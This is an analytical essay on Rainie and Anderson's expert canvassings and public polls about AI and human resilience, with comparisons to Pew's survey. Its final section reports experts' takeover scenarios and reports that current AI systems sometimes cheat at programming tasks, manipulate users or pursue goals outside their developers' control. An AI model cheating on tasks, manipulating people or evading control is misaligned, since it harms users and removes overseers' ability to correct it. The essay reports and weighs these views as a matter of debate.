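The work poll also found that 65% agreed that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful. Because the statement is conditional, agreeing with it doesn't mean expecting that loss, and some of the 65% may doubt that AI will make work less meaningful at all.

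The Imagining the Digital Future Center's own summaries sometimes lose these distinctions. Its web summary of *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) says that nearly two-thirds of adults think AI is likely to "seriously diminish" people's sense of purpose, agency and thinking. That figure, 64%, applies only to purpose, and the statement those respondents chose didn't include "seriously". On thinking, the poll found that 55% lacked confidence in other people.

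### Pew's experts and Rainie's experts

After Rainie left, Pew ran its own comparison of experts and the public in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew listed authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. From August to October 2024, it surveyed 1,013 of them who lived in the United States. It also polled 5,410 adults that August. As with Rainie's canvassings, the expert results describe only those who replied.

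Pew's experts were much more positive about AI than Rainie's. Among Pew's experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, and 15% were more concerned. In Rainie's fall 2023 canvassing, which asked about advances toward AGI, 37% were more concerned and fewer than one in five were more excited. The public was more negative than either group, with 51% more concerned and 11% more excited. The gap between experts and the public is therefore much larger with Pew's experts than with Rainie's.

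The two groups of experts gave more similar answers about specific areas of life. The table compares the shares expecting AI's impact to be more positive than negative, using Rainie and Anderson's 2023 canvassing and the fuller results from Pew Research Center (2025). The canvassing asked about 2040, while Pew asked about the next 20 years.

| Area | Rainie's experts, 2023 | Pew's experts, 2024 | Public, 2024 |
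|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 78% | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 72% | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 61% | 69% | 21% |
| Schools | 49% | 61% | 24% |
| Elections | 9% | 11% | 9% |

Both groups of experts were far more hopeful than the public about medical care and work, but almost nobody was hopeful about elections. So the gap between experts and the public depends on the subject as well as on which experts are asked. Rainie's 2025 and 2026 canvassings were about human capacities and resilience, which may worry experts more than medicine or the economy. Pew's experts never answered the questions about the 12 capacities, so nobody knows whether they would have been more hopeful about those too.

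An expert sample's results also depend on who is in it. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. The overall figure was 56%, but it would have been about 50% with equal numbers of men and women. Experts at companies were somewhat more hopeful than those at universities, 63% to 55%. All these figures are well above the public's 17%. Many of the experts also had a personal stake, with 76% expecting AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

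Pew's experts were less likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs over 20 years (39% vs. 64%), but more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% vs. 33%) and lawyers. The public was more likely to expect job losses among teachers.

The 64% in Pew's poll is well below the 83% who expected a net loss of jobs in the Center's October 2026 poll. Americans may have become more worried over those two years. But Pew also let people say that AI wouldn't make much difference to the number of jobs (14%) or that they weren't sure (16%).

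Pew's experts and the public largely agreed on regulation. Majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Majorities also had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, although only 39% of the experts who worked at companies felt this way.

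## What does Rainie conclude, and do his data support it?

Rainie has spent most of his career reporting what other people think, but his own view has become easier to make out. In *Lee Rainie on being human in 2035* (Dawson, 2025), a podcast interview, he described his and Anderson's reports as intentionally even-handed. A year later, in an interview with Follows in *The Future of You*, he called his and Anderson's report on resilience a "mini manifesto". He thinks AI unsettles people's belief that they are special, and that many of them may willingly hand over their judgment to it. He doubts that individuals can prevent this alone, so he wants institutions to act first.

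### How his argument runs

Rainie (2024) opened an essay with the old belief that humans rule the Earth, which he traced to the Bible and Aristotle. He argued that AI unsettles this belief because people will see machines match or beat them at the skills on which they have built their careers and identities. He expected people to put more value on traits such as moral reasoning, curiosity and empathy, but he called these uniquely human only "so far".

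He returned to that qualification in a plenary address in September 2025. Experts in the 2014 jobs canvassing had hoped that "soft skills" would save human workers. But Rainie said that computers increasingly imitate emotional, social and moral intelligence, so soft skills no longer set people apart as clearly. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Public fears about the impact of AI systems* (2025), this was why he and Anderson began to study the 12 human capacities.

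Rainie was surprised that better-educated people worried more than others in the July 2025 poll. He guessed that they feared losing white-collar jobs or were concerned about the well-being of large parts of society. The fear about jobs would fit his argument well, since AI has begun to copy the skills these workers are proud of. But he acknowledged that the poll had no question about people's reasons.

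Rainie told Dawson that "a portion of humanity" could become obsolete "by our own will", without machines having to push anyone aside. He compared this to the Pixar film *Wall-E*, in which people let machines run everything and stop caring. The slides for his plenary address, *Being human in the age of AI* (Rainie, 2025), include the prediction that new intelligences will be "seductive". He told Follows that part of the attraction is that people like shortcuts and AI's answers look complete even when they aren't. He also thinks AI agents will invite intimacy as social media invited attention, because an agent can act for people only if they trust it with private information.

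Rainie thinks people can't keep up through willpower alone, because AI is entering systems that already evaluate them and make predictions about them, often out of sight. He also expects AI agents to add to the load. He cited Robin Dunbar of Oxford, who estimated that people can manage about 150 relationships. On top of those, Rainie expects people to deal with their own agents and those of other people, companies and governments.

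Institutions have expertise and enforcement powers that individuals lack. Rainie wants people to be able to contest what AI systems do and to find out who is responsible for a mistake. If nobody can work that out, he said, perhaps the systems shouldn't have so much power. In an October 2026 statement published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, he urged employers and institutions to build an "infrastructure to support human resilience".

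Rainie is still hopeful, and he ends his 2024 essay by saying that humans remade themselves when they mastered fire, took up farming and built industry. This is encouraging but weak evidence that they can do so again with AI, because most of those changes took many generations and none of the tools involved could imitate empathy.

While talking to Dawson, Rainie also noticed a pattern in the 2025 canvassing. Experts leaned positive on curiosity, creativity and decision-making, and only mildly negative on metacognition. He thought these capacities were the basis of good leadership, which might help people overcome their other difficulties. But no question in the canvassing was about leadership, and the kind of leader he described also needs social and emotional intelligence, one of the capacities the same experts were most pessimistic about.

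### How worried the 2026 experts were

The Imagining the Digital Future Center headlined its April 2026 press release "Experts Call for Radical Change Across Institutions and Social Structures", but the experts' multiple-choice answers were less alarming. In the topline results, 53% expected most people to be very or somewhat resilient in adjusting to AI's role, and 45% expected them to be a little resilient or not at all. On satisfaction with AI's influence over their lives, 31% expected most people to be more satisfied than dissatisfied, 32% expected the opposite, and 33% expected an even balance.

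*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) puts the more pessimistic result first. Its executive summary lists the 45% under "Resilience worries" and then says that "about half" expected people to be resilient. It also reports that "only 33%" expected more satisfaction and 31% more dissatisfaction. This doesn't match the topline, a small error that makes the experts look slightly more optimistic than they were.

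Most experts avoided the extremes on resilience, with 43% choosing "somewhat" and 36% choosing "a little". The hopeful majority depends on counting "somewhat" as hopeful, although it is rather similar to "a little". Grouping "somewhat" with the lower answers instead gives 88% who expected most people to be less than very resilient.

These answers are consistent with a call for radical change. An expert might expect people to cope fairly well because governments and schools will help them, and the question didn't say whether to assume such help. People might also cope without keeping control. Alf Rehn, an innovation professor at the University of Southern Denmark, warned in his essay of resilience that "looks like stability but is actually surrender". An expert who expected people to adjust to AI by letting it decide for them could have answered either that they would be resilient or that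 they wouldn't.

The question about satisfaction has the same problem. The people in *Wall-E* are perfectly satisfied, so an expert who shared Rainie's fear could still have given the most positive answer.

Rainie told Dawson that he and Anderson tend to treat a result as notable when two-thirds or more of the experts agree, and that they have often reported closer results as "split verdicts". By that standard, the finding that 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role within ten years is notable. The answers on resilience and satisfaction are split verdicts, and so is the finding that 56% expected AI to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activity.

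### Where "institutions first" comes from

The question of whether institutions or individuals should act first comes from the essays, not from any published multiple-choice question. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *New Report* (2026), the April press release, attributes the call for a coordinated "resilience infrastructure" to the "vast majority of expert respondents". That can't be right if it means all 386 respondents. By the release's count, only 251 of them wrote anything, so even if every one of those had made this call, they would have been 65% of respondents. The claim could still be true of the essayists.

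Rainie said in the release that the theme was a major surprise, because he and Anderson had been wondering about individual resilience when they wrote the questions. That is true of the multiple-choice question on resilience, which was about "most people". But the essay prompt asked how "individuals and societies" might respond, and what would reinforce "human and systems resilience", so answers about institutions are weaker evidence than they would be if unprompted. The invitation list also included many people who work in government, law and internet policy, who could be expected to think of institutions.

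Readers also can't easily check how common the theme was. Anderson and Rainie placed each essay in one of 11 chapters according to one of its main points. The chapter on institutions has about 40 of the more than 200 essays, but that isn't a fair count of support for the theme. For example, Jerome Glenn's essay is almost entirely about international regulation but appears in the chapter on human agency. By contrast, Stephan Humer, an internet sociologist in Berlin, argued that resilience depends mainly on individuals learning to manage risks, decide well and live with uncertainty, though he included making use of institutions.

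Rainie told Follows that AI was "a big help" in making a first cut of the themes, but according to the method notes, LLMs made no substantial contribution. Both could be true if he and Anderson heavily reworked the model's suggestions, as he said they did. They published the essays, so someone else could count how many put institutions before individuals.

The unpublished estimates of how many people will master eight dimensions of resilience matter more. These dimensions include "information wisdom", which covers independent judgment and telling fact from fiction, and "digital boundaries and autonomy", which covers protecting one's attention and disconnecting when necessary. Rainie fears that a portion of humanity may give up its judgment, and these estimates come closer than any published result to measuring how large a portion the experts had in mind. If the experts expected most people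 to master these skills, the case that individual effort isn't enough would be weaker.

The Center's explanation is that the essays did not address the eight dimensions. That is a good reason not to organize the essays around them, but it doesn't explain why the topline omits the eight sets of percentages, which could have been published without essays. There is no sign that Rainie and Anderson were hiding an awkward result, but without them nobody outside the project can tell whether the answers support their conclusion.

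Even if institutions should act first, people may not trust them to. Rainie told Follows that the idea is "a tough sell", particularly in the United States, where trust in institutions has fallen for two generations. He was more hopeful about local groups, because neighbors have to work together to fix a sewer or get through a disaster. But in his October 2026 poll, Americans rated every local institution it asked about as more unprepared than prepared for changes in the job market, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center. Neighbors helping one another may do better than formal institutions, but the published findings don't cover that.

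In the same poll, 60% of adults agreed that workers must adapt on their own rather than expect outside help. Some may have agreed because they doubt that help will come, rather than because they reject "institutions first". Fifty-two percent of jobholders said training on AI's limits and on when human judgment should take priority would be extremely or very helpful.

The public may also have different institutions in mind than the experts do. Elon University's *Elon survey finds most Americans believe human purpose is in peril* (2026) reports that adults rated technology companies among the most effective at helping people adapt, but many of the 2026 essayists wanted institutions to restrain those companies. Rainie and Anderson are right that the public shares some of the experts' core concerns, but this doesn't mean the public shares the experts' remedy.

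### Gradual loss of control or extinction?

In the April release, Anderson described a gradual transfer of human agency to AI, until people find it hard to question or even notice what has changed. She said this, "not a single catastrophic AI event", was the central risk the experts described. In comments to Follows, Rainie similarly contrasted a meteor strike with a "quiet takeover", and said he found the argument for a quiet takeover reasonable.

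Several respondents feared something worse. In the full report by Anderson and Rainie, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher in Montreal, objected that the questions seemed to assume humans would still exist. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence in all areas in roughly five years unless something changes. He thinks humanity could then lose all power and die out, quickly or gradually, and that this could be more likely than not. He called other efforts at resilience "meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and wanted an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

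Mikhail Samin, a co-founder of the AI Governance and Safety Institute, says the likely effect of AI on people is "that people stop existing". He argues that developers know how to make AI more powerful but have no idea how to stop a sufficiently powerful system from pursuing random goals outside their control.

Nisan Stiennon, the former OpenAI staff member, gave a longer version of this argument. He expects that within ten years AI will be able to outperform any human at most tasks of economic or strategic importance. Today's systems mostly try to help and obey people, but they sometimes cheat at programming tasks or manipulate users. The methods for aligning them, or getting them to do what the people they work for want, don't always work. Stiennon thinks developers very likely won't have fixed this before AI is helping to grow food, advise governments and guide armies.

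He described three ways this could lead to extinction. AI might overthrow people suddenly. People might lose control without noticing and dwindle over a generation. Or some companies and governments might control their own AI but fail to protect people from pollution and war caused by other systems. He wanted countries to restrict AI that can outthink people until alignment methods catch up.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the *AI Panic* newsletter, argued that people shape AI through the data they choose, the goals they set and the rules they make. She wrote that societies met earlier technologies such as electricity and cars with fear and backlash, then reduced the harm with regulation, standards and new skills. She expects AI to increase human agency if people use it well, which includes checking its answers and demanding human review when the stakes are high.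 Her argument depends on people being able to correct their mistakes as they go, but Krueger, Samin and Stiennon fear an AI that people can no longer correct, which was never a problem with electricity.

Doc Searls, an internet pioneer, was hopeful about personal AI that people would own and run themselves. It could help them manage their schedules, finances and property without being "another suction cup on a corporate tentacle". Owning the AI would settle whom it is meant to work for, but Samin's concern would remain, because a system may still not pursue its owner's goals.

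The writer David Brin came closer to answering him by proposing that AI systems hold one another accountable, as rival lawyers, businesses and scientists do. Brin called this the only method that ever tamed human predators. His proposal would still require some AI systems that people could trust to report on the others.

Anderson's contrast between gradual loss and sudden catastrophe leaves out part of this disagreement. Krueger and Stiennon both describe gradual routes to extinction, and the early stages could look much like the drift she describes. An anonymous computer scientist in the same chapter expected people to rely on AI in one area after another as it became more competent than humans, and warned that this "may eventually end badly for humankind". These writers disagree with the more hopeful ones about whether people will still be able to reverse the process, and so about whether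 to help society adjust to more powerful AI or stop companies from building it.

Anderson and Rainie included these essays and introduced several of them with a note that mentions possible extinction. The press release doesn't mention extinction, though it quotes Srinivasan Ramani, an Internet Hall of Fame member, who called AI the surest way to a global catastrophe that humanity has invented. Anderson may well be right about what most essayists emphasized. But the essayists were answering a prompt about resilience and coping strategies, and those who didn't mention extinction may have thought it unlikely or off topic.

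The published multiple-choice answers don't show how common either view is. They cover how satisfied and how resilient people will be, and neither question had an option for human extinction. An expert who expected extinction could have chosen "not at all resilient", chosen "not sure" or skipped the question. So the 9% who chose "not at all resilient" may include some who expected everyone to die and others who expected people to be miserable.

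In the fall of 2023, the Center asked its experts more directly whether AGI might someday threaten humanity's existence, and they split almost evenly. This suggests that more than a few essayists shared the worry. But the question covered only that possibility, and an expert could have thought it likely while agreeing with Anderson that gradual loss of agency is the central risk.
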